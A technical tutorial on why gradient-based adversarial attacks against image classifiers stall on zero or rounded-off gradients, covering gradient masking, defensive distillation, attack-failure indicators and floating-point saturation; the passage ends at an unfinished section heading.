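# Zero and near-zero gradients in adversarial attacks: causes, random fallback perturbations and gradient masking

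## How gradient attacks work and why a zero gradient stops them

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. In an image, the alteration may shift each pixel by a few shades, too little for a person to see. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for such inputs. Researchers use attacks mainly to test models. They attack every image in a test set and report the model's robust accuracy, which is the share of images it still classifies correctly.

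Most strong attacks use the gradient of the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel changes, and the attack changes the pixels in the direction that raises it. When the computed gradient is zero, the attack has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged. The model then passes the test even if it is vulnerable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradients that standard attacks could not use. With attacks adapted to each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

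### The classifier, its loss and the budget

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the model predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class y:

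CE(x, y) = −log p_y

Cross-entropy is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. An attack needs its input gradient, the derivative with respect to each pixel. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it in terms of the gradients of the logits:

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, with the sum running over the wrong classes i

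In the cross-entropy gradient, the correct class's logit gradient is multiplied by 1 − p_y in magnitude, and each wrong class's by pᵢ. These probabilities all shrink as the model grows more confident in the right answer, so the cross-entropy gradient at an image can be tiny even when the logits are highly sensitive to the pixels.

An attacker who could change an image without limit would always succeed, so a test sets a perturbation budget ε and a norm in which to measure it. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same perturbation can have very different sizes in the two norms, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is stated. On a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of about 5.5.

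Anyone testing a model's robustness also has to state what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its parameters, which is called the white-box setting. Gradient attacks belong to this setting because computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals.

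### One signed step, or many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each component, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a non-zero component moves by the full ε. The method treats the loss as linear near the image. Each pixel then contributes its own change multiplied by its slope, so the loss increases most under an L∞ limit when every pixel moves as far as the limit allows in the direction of its slope. Goodfellow and colleagues also used this linear approximation to explain why invisible changes do so much damage. If a linear function has n inputs and weights of average size m, the signed step shifts its output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels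 while the change to each pixel stays at ε. With ε = 0.25, they raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, and a direction that is right at the clean image may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, frame the attack as a maximisation problem, finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and give the L∞ update as

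xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss at xᵗ) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and for L2 it shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Implementations also keep pixels between 0 and 1. FGSM is one PGD step with α = ε, as described in the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*. In that chapter's MNIST run, 20 PGD steps within an L∞ budget of 0.1 raised an ordinary network's error from about 1% to about 71%.

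Attacks with an L2 budget divide the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign. This gives a vector of length 1, which they multiply by the step size. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the one-step version "Fast Gradient L2".

A three-pixel image is enough to follow the arithmetic. Take x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and two classes, A (correct) and B, with logits

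z_A = 0 and z_B = 30x₁ − 40x₂ − 11.6

At this image z_B = −4.6, so the logit gap is 4.6 and the model gives A a probability of 0.99. The gradient of z_A is zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is p_B, about 0.01, times the gradient of z_B. That comes to roughly (0.30, −0.40, 0). With a budget of ε = 0.1:

| Attack | Resulting image | z_B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) | −4.6 | A |
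| FGSM | (0.60, 0.10, 0.80) | 2.4 | B |
| L∞ PGD, α = 0.04, after 1 step | (0.54, 0.16, 0.80) | −1.8 | A |
| L∞ PGD, α = 0.04, after 2 steps | (0.58, 0.12, 0.80) | 1.0 | B |
| One L2 step of length 0.1 | (0.56, 0.12, 0.80) | 0.4 | B |

A third PGD step would move the first two pixels to 0.62 and 0.08, and the projection would bring them back to 0.60 and 0.10, the limits of the perturbation budget.

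### What each rule does with a zero

The third pixel never moves because its gradient component is 0 and the sign of 0 is 0. The example in PyTorch's *torch.sign* documentation turns 0.7, −1.2, 0 and 2.3 into 1, −1, 0 and 1. An L2 step also leaves the pixel unchanged, since 0 divided by the gradient's norm of 0.5 is still 0. The zero is correct here because neither logit depends on x₃, so the attack loses nothing.

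A computed zero that should have been a small non-zero number weakens the attack more, because that pixel's contribution is lost. By the εmn argument, losing half the pixels roughly halves the attack's effect on a linear model. Croce and Hein measured a severe case in a classifier for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), where the computed gradient was zero in almost every component. PGD was ineffective against this classifier until they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions.

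If every component of the gradient is zero, an L∞ attack adds nothing to the image. More steps do not help, because PGD stays at the same point and computes the same zero gradient each time. A model with random parts can behave differently, since its gradient may change from one call to the next. An L2 attack that divides by the gradient's norm computes 0/0, which gives NaN ("not a number"), and the NaN spreads to every pixel of the image. Library code usually guards against this. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for PyTorch, adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the norm before dividing, so a zero gradient gives a zero step. This prevents the numerical error, but the attack then fails without any visible sign.

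SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a worked example in the documentation of another attack library, shows such a failure on three MNIST digits. The attack was PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and 200 steps of 0.005, which together could cover more than three times the distance to the edge of the budget. Robust accuracy stayed at 1.00, but fell to 0.00 when the same attack used a loss computed directly from the logits. The sample is tiny, but both runs used the same model, images and budget, so adversarial examples existed within the first attack's budget.

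A very small gradient, unlike a zero one, still gives the attack a direction. Multiplying both logits of the three-pixel classifier by 5 changes no predictions, because the larger logit stays larger. At the clean image, however, p_B falls to about 10⁻¹⁰ and the gradient shrinks to roughly (1.5 × 10⁻⁸, −2.1 × 10⁻⁸, 0). Its signs are still +1, −1 and 0, so FGSM still produces (0.60, 0.10, 0.80), which the model still labels B. Dividing the gradient by its norm gives (0.6, −0.8, 0) as before, and the constant Torchattacks adds to the norm shortens the step by less than half a percent.

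A gradient this small weakens only attacks that use the raw gradient. With a step size of 0.1, such an attack would move no pixel by more than about 2 × 10⁻⁹. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* describes the same problem with real images, where the gradients had L2 lengths between 0.000002 and 0.003 and a raw step barely changed the picture. The tutorial solved it by normalising the step.

Multiplying the original logits by 50 instead makes p_B about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0, so the whole computed gradient is exactly 0. None of the attacks changes the input, although (0.60, 0.10, 0.80) is still inside the budget and the model still misclassifies it. Signed and normalised steps can compensate for a very small gradient, but not for a zero gradient, because it has no direction. Even a gradient of 10⁻⁸ is harmless only if its direction is right. If rounding error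 has scrambled its signs, these attacks take a full-sized step in the wrong direction.

### A failed attack is weak evidence

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check, but a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Robust accuracy counts the images on which the search failed, so it is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation. If a model classifies 60% of its test images correctly under PGD, its worst-case accuracy is 60% or less, and the PGD result alone cannot show how much less. Equivalently, the error rate under attack is a lower bound on the true worst-case error rate, as Goodfellow (2018) explains in *New CleverHans Feature*. A lower bound on robustness requires a proof, and Carlini and colleagues note that current proof techniques often work only for networks designed for them.

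How loose the bound is depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues give the best-known reason for trusting PGD. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the runs ended at very similar loss values with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, though they grant that isolated higher peaks may exist. The conjecture compares PGD only with other gradient-based attacks, so it gives no reason to trust PGD on a model whose gradient is uninformative.

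### Gradient masking

The term "gradient masking" comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), who used it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that construct a model which "does not have useful gradients". Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its closest match in the training data and has no gradient to follow. They objected that hiding the direction of an attack does not remove the adversarial examples.

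They demonstrated this by querying the target model for labels, training a substitute network to imitate it, and attacking the substitute. FGSM failed when they computed it directly on a model protected by defensive distillation (training a network on another network's softened probabilities), but examples computed on the substitute fooled the protected model. They also tested a model trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, direct FGSM succeeded 10% of the time, while examples from the substitute succeeded 39% of the time. When the model was trained with ε = 0.3 instead, both rates were close to 1% at the same budget, which is consistent with a real gain in robustness, at least against these two attacks.

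Later authors widened the definition of gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) includes gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues reserve "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. In all these uses, adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them. A zero gradient alone is therefore not masking. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label has a zero gradient everywhere, but no perturbation would change that label.

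Gradient masking can occur without a zero gradient. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 16/255. The network correctly classified 71% of clean images and 88.5% of images attacked by FGSM with the same budget, so the attack made the images easier to classify. PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. Gomes found that in networks of this kind, the loss along the gradient direction rises sharply near the image and then falls, so a single long step overshoots the peak. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. More iterations can therefore help an attack overcome a misleading gradient, but they don't help an attack that starts where the gradient is exactly zero. A tester can detect a zero gradient by printing its norm, but the norm would look normal in a network like Gomes's, where the loss is steep around each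 image.

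## Tracing where the gradient disappears

When an attack stalls, the fix depends on where the gradient disappears. A different loss function helps if the softmax has saturated, but not if the network rounds its inputs. To find where the gradient disappears, the tester logs every step of the attack, differentiates backwards through the model until the first all-zero gradient appears, and identifies the operation that produced it.

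### Logging every step

At every step, the tester records the loss, the largest absolute component of the input gradient, and the share of components that are exactly 0. The code has to read the gradient before it takes signs or divides by the norm, because both operations erase the gradient's size. It also has to record these values separately for each image, because an average over 100 images can be positive even if 99 of them have a zero gradient.

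The gradient's largest component by magnitude distinguishes an exact zero gradient from a very small one, which signed steps can still use. The share of zero components shows whether only part of the gradient has vanished, as in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 classifier, where a few components survived but PGD still failed. If the gradient is zero and the loss stays constant from the first step to the last, the attack never moved. If the gradient is not zero but the loss still fails to rise, the direction or the step size is wrong, and looking for zeros will not help.

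The SecML-Torch example logs the loss and the gradient norm during a PGD attack that left accuracy at 1.00 after 200 steps. An attack can stall like this because its steps are too small or because its gradient is zero. These steps were large enough that the attack could have reached the edge of the perturbation budget, but the logged gradient norm had vanished. Since the attack also had no random start, it never left the clean image.

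### Differentiating backwards

Automatic differentiation starts at the loss and works back towards the pixels, multiplying the gradient by each layer's own derivatives. Once every component is zero, all later products are zero too, so an all-zero input gradient doesn't show where the zeros began. To find out, the tester saves the gradient at each intermediate tensor (the array of numbers that one layer passes to the next) and checks these gradients in order, starting nearest the loss. The gradient disappeared in the operation between the last tensor with a non-zero gradient and the first with an all-zero gradient. In PyTorch, calling `retain_grad()` on a tensor before the backward pass keeps its gradient.

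For the three-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 50, the loss at the clean image is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's log-probability is −1, as it should be. One operation further back, the gradient at the two logits is (0, 0), so the pixel gradient is (0, 0, 0). The gradient therefore disappears in the softmax. To confirm this, the tester can start the backward pass at z_B instead of at the loss. This gives a pixel gradient of (1500, −2000, 0), so the part of the model before the softmax still has a usable gradient.

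SecML-Torch's successful second attack works in the same way. Its loss is a difference between logits, so the backward pass skips the softmax.

In a network with skip connections, a zero gradient on only one branch does not explain a zero gradient at the pixels. A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output, so the gradient can be zero on one branch and intact on the other.

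### Matching the zero to a cause

| Cause | Where the zero first appears | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated output | At the logits, with a loss of 0 or almost 0 | The gradient usually returns in 64-bit arithmetic, or when the tester differentiates a logit |
| Softmax applied twice | At the logits, with a loss of about 1.46 for ten classes | The model's last layer is already a softmax |
| Stationary start | Often at the logits, though no probability is close to 0 or 1 | The gradient returns after a small shift of the image |
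| Plateau or non-differentiable operation | At the input of one particular operation | The gradient stays zero after small shifts and in 64-bit arithmetic |
| Very long computation | After a steady decline over many layers | The logged norms shrink layer by layer |
| Detached tensor | No gradient exists beyond one operation | PyTorch returns an error or an empty gradient |

Saturation, a stationary start and a doubled softmax can all make the gradient first become zero at the logits, so the location alone does not identify the cause. In a saturated model, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the loss to 0, whereas a doubled softmax keeps the loss above 0. PyTorch's cross-entropy function applies softmax itself, so if the model has already applied it, the function receives numbers between 0 and 1 instead of raw logits. With ten classes, it then can't give the correct class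 a probability above e/(e + 9), or about 0.23, so the loss never falls below about 1.46, however confident the model is. Removing the extra softmax corrects the loss, but a very confident model may still be saturated afterwards.

An attack can start at a point where the gradient is zero because of the loss the attacker chose. Some losses measure how far the model's output has moved from its output on the clean image. Such a loss is at its minimum on the clean image, so its gradient there is zero even if the model is not confident.

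Rounding and thresholding have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because their output is constant between jumps. A smooth function can have nearly the same effect. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a network built from sigmoids, S-shaped functions that flatten out at 0 and 1. An extra term in the training loss pushed the sigmoids towards their flat ends, and gradient attacks failed. In such a network, the gradient vanishes before it reaches the pixels whichever loss the attacker uses, so switching to a loss on the logits does not help.

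In a very long computation, the gradient disappears over many operations rather than at a single one. If each of 150 layers halves the gradient, a gradient that starts at 1 shrinks to about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the result rounds to exactly 0. A defence that runs an image through many rounds of processing before classifying it can produce the same decline.

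A detached tensor is a coding fault. Converting a tensor to a NumPy array, or calling `detach()` on it, cuts the record that PyTorch needs for differentiation. If this cuts every path to the pixels, PyTorch normally reports an error or returns an empty gradient, so the fault is easy to miss only if the attack code replaces the empty gradient with zeros. A cut on only one of several paths is harder to notice because the remaining gradient is incomplete but not zero.

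### The case of defensive distillation

SecML-Torch's student network comes from defensive distillation, the best-known defence with this fault. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method trains two networks of the same architecture, using a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The first network trains at a high temperature and then assigns probabilities to all the training images. The second network trains on those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then sets the second network's temperature back to 1 for use.

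Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with a saliency-map attack, which uses gradients to choose a few pixels and changes them greatly. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. The mean gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 on the ordinary network. They took this as evidence that distillation had made the model smoother, so that an attacker would need larger perturbations. However, they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and most of those gradients were probably exact zeros.

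In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with small changes to the saliency-map attack (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*). The most important was dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax. Their attack turned 96.4% of MNIST images into a chosen wrong class while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed more pixels. They note that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

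The same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped FGSM. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, distillation at T = 100 reduced FGSM's success rate from 88.03% to less than 1.5%. This was evidence from a second attack, but FGSM also relies on the gradient that distillation had removed.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, traced the failure to the size of the logits. During training, the distilled network compensates for the division by T by learning to produce logits about T times larger. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided, so its output rounds to 1 for one class and 0 for the others, and the gradient rounds to 0. The absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and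 482 in the distilled one.

Their new attacks, which compute the loss from the logits, succeeded on every image they tried. With randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the mean L2 distance to an adversarial example from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But a higher temperature did not increase the distance further. Between T = 1 and T = 100, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05, while the saliency-map attack's success rate fell steeply.

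Carlini and Wagner also found failures that checking for zero gradients would not reveal. One version of the saliency-map attack uses the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it still failed on distilled networks. This version gives equal weight to all changes in the logits, including changes to classes so unlikely that the softmax output stays the same, and distillation enlarges those irrelevant changes. FGSM also kept failing after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simple gradient-sign attack aimed at a chosen class gets past distillation, so whatever stopped FGSM did not stop every gradient-sign attack. A tester who has restored the gradient still has to check that the attack works.

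In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), who invented the defence, also attribute the break to gradient masking. They propose a variant that keeps T at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, attacks computed directly on the new model did about as well as attacks transferred from other models. They took this as a sign that masking was less likely, though they called the evaluation preliminary.

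### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automated this kind of debugging in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Each of their six indicators detects one known failure and has a matching remedy.

| Indicator | Condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | Every component of the input gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty operation, usually with that of the identity function |
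| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over random changes to the input |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a different point that is not adversarial | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps contributed 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
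| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in model that the attack used, but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation budget | Change the loss |

The order of the checks saves computation. The tester first checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a small random sample (Pintor and colleagues used ten images), because either fault would make a full attack pointless. After the full attack, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these explains why, the tester runs the unconstrained attack on a small sample.

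Pintor and colleagues found the "silent success" fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The versions they examined returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

They then re-evaluated seven published defences on 100 images each, first with the original attack settings and then with the remedies applied.

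| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | After repair | Indicators raised by the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all (each layer keeps only its largest outputs) | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
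| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector of adversarial inputs) | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression of inputs | 74% | 1% | Unavailable gradients when attacked directly, transfer failure otherwise |
| Deep neural rejection (a class for suspicious inputs) | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

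Only distillation and JPEG compression triggered the indicator for unavailable gradients. A tester who checked only for zero gradients would have found nothing wrong in the other five evaluations, although all five greatly overstated robustness. For the two defences that detect or reject suspicious inputs, part of the problem was that the attack used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so its steps were too small. As controls, Pintor and colleagues attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one (trained on adversarial examples). Neither triggered any indicator, and their robust accuracy was 0% and 48% respectively.

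The distilled network also shows why the gradient check has to come first. The measure behind its incomplete-optimisation indicator was 0.00000, the same as for a perfectly converged attack, because the loss curve is flat both when an attack never moves and when it has converged. The measure of unstable predictions was also 0.00000, because the loss hardly changes around a saturated image.

The unavailable-gradients indicator triggers only if all gradient components are zero, so a single nonzero component prevents it from triggering. The logged share of zeros shows when a gradient is only partly zero.

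Pintor and colleagues also tested six models with published robustness claims, using a self-tuning version of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten sampled images for every model, and on all ten for one of them. They call the evaluations unreliable because some image of another class must be reachable when the perturbation has no limit. The failures show that the optimiser gets stuck, but Pintor and colleagues did not report repaired attacks on these models, so their results don't show how far robust accuracy would fall. They also warn that an evaluation that raises no indicator may still miss a stronger attack.

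### The share of zeros and the loss curve as evidence

The share of zero components in the gradient varies from image to image within a single model. Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this share the Zero Gradient Percentage and compute it from clipped gradients, so it may differ from a raw count of zeros. The images with the lowest percentages were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly chosen ones. The measure carried over between network architectures, so an attacker can compute it on one model and use it to choose promising inputs for another. Choosing inputs this way improved on two standard types of black-box attack, which have no access to the target's internals, by 44.9% and 30.4% on average.

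These results rank images by how easily an attack succeeds, but they do not establish that an image with many zeros is safe. A zero component may mean that the pixel has no influence on the logits, like the third pixel of the three-pixel classifier, or that rounding has removed a real influence. Images with a high share of zeros are therefore the ones to trace first when debugging. If the logits respond to the pixels whose components are zero, the high share of zeros comes from a fault in the attack.

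*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examined whether the loss curve and the gradient's direction are evidence of robustness. Durgule trained three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One was trained only on clean images, and the other two on a mixture of clean and PGD images, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 respectively. Durgule then recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images for each model. The two adversarially trained models ended with similar mean losses, 0.388 and 0.440. Yet under attack with ε = 0.2, the model trained with ε = 0.1 kept only 8.35% robust accuracy, while the other kept 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones.

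However, the comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, and at that budget the models' robust accuracies were also close (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar curves are to be expected. The experiment still shows that a loss curve recorded at one budget does not reliably predict robustness at a larger one.

The gradient's direction gave a clearer result. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the model adversarially trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with ε = 0.2, although the paper's abstract describes the two as similar in this respect. The model trained with ε = 0.2 had the less steady gradient but was far more robust at the larger budget, so an unsteady gradient is not proof of masking, nor is a steady one proof of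 robustness.

The number of steps before the predicted label first changed separated the three models best. Most images changed label immediately on the model trained only on clean images, while many kept their label for all 20 steps on the model trained with ε = 0.2. This count is close to robust accuracy measured at each step, and it has the same weakness, because an image whose gradient is zero also keeps its label for all 20 steps.

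## Overconfident models: why the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and which losses avoid it

The saturation that made attacks on defensive distillation fail also occurs in undefended networks. The size of the computed cross-entropy gradient depends on the logit gap Δ and the number format. Losses computed directly from the logits avoid the rounding to zero but have other weaknesses.

### The gradient at the logits

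Written in terms of the logits, cross-entropy is

CE = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to any logit zⱼ is exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is pⱼ. The term −z_y contributes −1, but only for the correct class. So

∂CE/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂CE/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every wrong class i

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the softmax output minus the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The backward pass starts from these K numbers, one per class, and multiplies each by the gradient of its logit. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the K numbers add up to 0 in exact arithmetic, so the correct class's number cancels the sum of the others.

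With two classes, the wrong class's term is e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ) and the correct class's term is its negative. At a gap of Δ = 5, they are 0.0067 and −0.0067. For large gaps, both are close to e^−Δ in size.

### Where rounding removes each term

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits and a separate exponent, so it can store 10⁻²⁰ accurately, but 1 − 10⁻²⁰ rounds to 1. The correct class's term can therefore round to zero, because it is the difference between 1 and a number very close to 1, while the wrong class's term is itself a small number and can be stored accurately.

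To calculate p_y, softmax code divides by 1 + e^−Δ. Once the gap Δ reaches 24 ln 2 (about 17), e^−Δ is at most 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸), so the sum rounds to 1, p_y becomes exactly 1, and the correct class's term becomes 0. Rounding also makes the term inaccurate at smaller gaps, with an error of up to about 0.1% at Δ = 10 and 20% at Δ = 15.

The wrong class's term stays nonzero at much larger gaps. It keeps full precision up to a gap of about 87, where it equals 2⁻¹²⁶. Beyond that it is subnormal and loses significant digits as it shrinks, until it rounds to 0 at a gap of about 104. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put this last threshold at 103.28, where e^−Δ equals the smallest subnormal number, but rounding to the nearest number keeps the term nonzero up to a slightly larger gap.

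The same calculation for other formats, with two classes, gives these gaps:

| Format | Correct class's term becomes 0 | Wrong class's term becomes subnormal | Wrong class's term becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 9.7 | 17.3 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87.3 | 104.0 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 708.4 | 745.1 |

Between gaps of about 17 and 104, then, a 32-bit gradient can look healthy although the correct class's logit no longer contributes to it. A small change to the three-pixel classifier shows the possible damage. Adding the same quantity to both logits leaves every probability unchanged, so subtract 60x₁ from each:

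z_A = −60x₁ and z_B = −30x₁ − 40x₂ − 11.6

Multiplying both by 5 gives a gap of 23 at the clean image. The exact gradient is still about (1.5 × 10⁻⁸, −2.1 × 10⁻⁸, 0), but in 32-bit arithmetic A's term is 0, and only p_B times the gradient of z_B remains, which is about (−1.5 × 10⁻⁸, −2.1 × 10⁻⁸, 0). The gradient's sign for the first pixel is now wrong. With ε = 0.1, FGSM produces (0.40, 0.10, 0.80), where the gap is still 18 and the model still predicts A. PGD with steps of 0.04 ends at the same point, because the gap never becomes small enough for the missing term to return. Both attacks miss the adversarial example (0.60, 0.10, 0.80), which is still within the budget.

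Attack code can prevent this error by subtracting the largest logit from all the logits and differentiating through the subtraction. Each wrong class's probability then multiplies the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the largest logit, so the correct class's contribution is no longer a separate term that can round to zero. PyTorch's cross-entropy function also subtracts the largest logit, but its backward pass still uses p_y − 1.

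### Saturation without a defence

Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can reduce cross-entropy further just by enlarging its logits, so an easy task tends to produce very large gaps between them. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found an example in classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. They had added no defence, and believe they were the first to report zero gradients in undefended models.

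Their Gray-B dataset contains 42,679 greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels, showing either blank or filled bubbles. Gray-C adds 423,703 "swatches" of random noise, designed to lie near the border between the two classes. Nearly all the networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy on held-out bubbles, whichever dataset they were trained on.

Mahmood and colleagues first ran 20-step PGD on three of their models: a linear support vector machine (SVM), a network with three convolutional layers called SimpleCNN, and the deeper ResNet-20. The L∞ budget was 0.031 and the step size 0.00155. They attacked 500 correctly classified marks and 500 non-marks from the bubble images, and the same numbers of swatches. At the first step they found the following numbers of images with a zero gradient, each out of 500:

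| Model | Training set | Marks | Non-marks | Mark swatches | Non-mark swatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Gray-B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Gray-B | 500 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Gray-B | 500 | 500 | 496 | 500 |
| SVM | Gray-C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Gray-C | 498 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Gray-C | 23 | 156 | 304 | 60 |

To find the cause, they calculated the last layer of a ResNet-20 by hand for two similar-looking mark swatches. The gradient was zero for swatch A, which had logits of 49.218 and −48.582 (a gap of 97.8), but nonzero for swatch B, which had logits of 18.516 and −18.059 (a gap of 36.6).

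For swatch A, the wrong class's probability is e^−97.8, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. Mahmood and colleagues give it as 0 and attribute this to underflow, but standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent it as a subnormal number, about 240 times the smallest one. It becomes 0 only if the hardware flushes subnormal numbers to zero, which GPU code may do for speed. Even without flushing, a gradient this small rounds to 0 if an earlier layer multiplies it by anything smaller than about 1/480.

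For swatch B, the wrong class's probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, far above the subnormal range. The correct class's reported probability is 0.9999999, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is exactly 1. Swatch B therefore has a non-zero gradient that lacks the correct class's term. The missing term probably does little harm here, because the two logits are almost equal and opposite, and if their gradients are too, either one alone gives the right direction.

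Mahmood and colleagues also suspect TensorFloat-32, which PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on recent NVIDIA GPUs. This format stores fewer significant digits than the ordinary 32-bit format but has the same exponent range. It can change the logits slightly, but it does not lower the logit gap at which an exponential underflows.

### What a change of loss revealed

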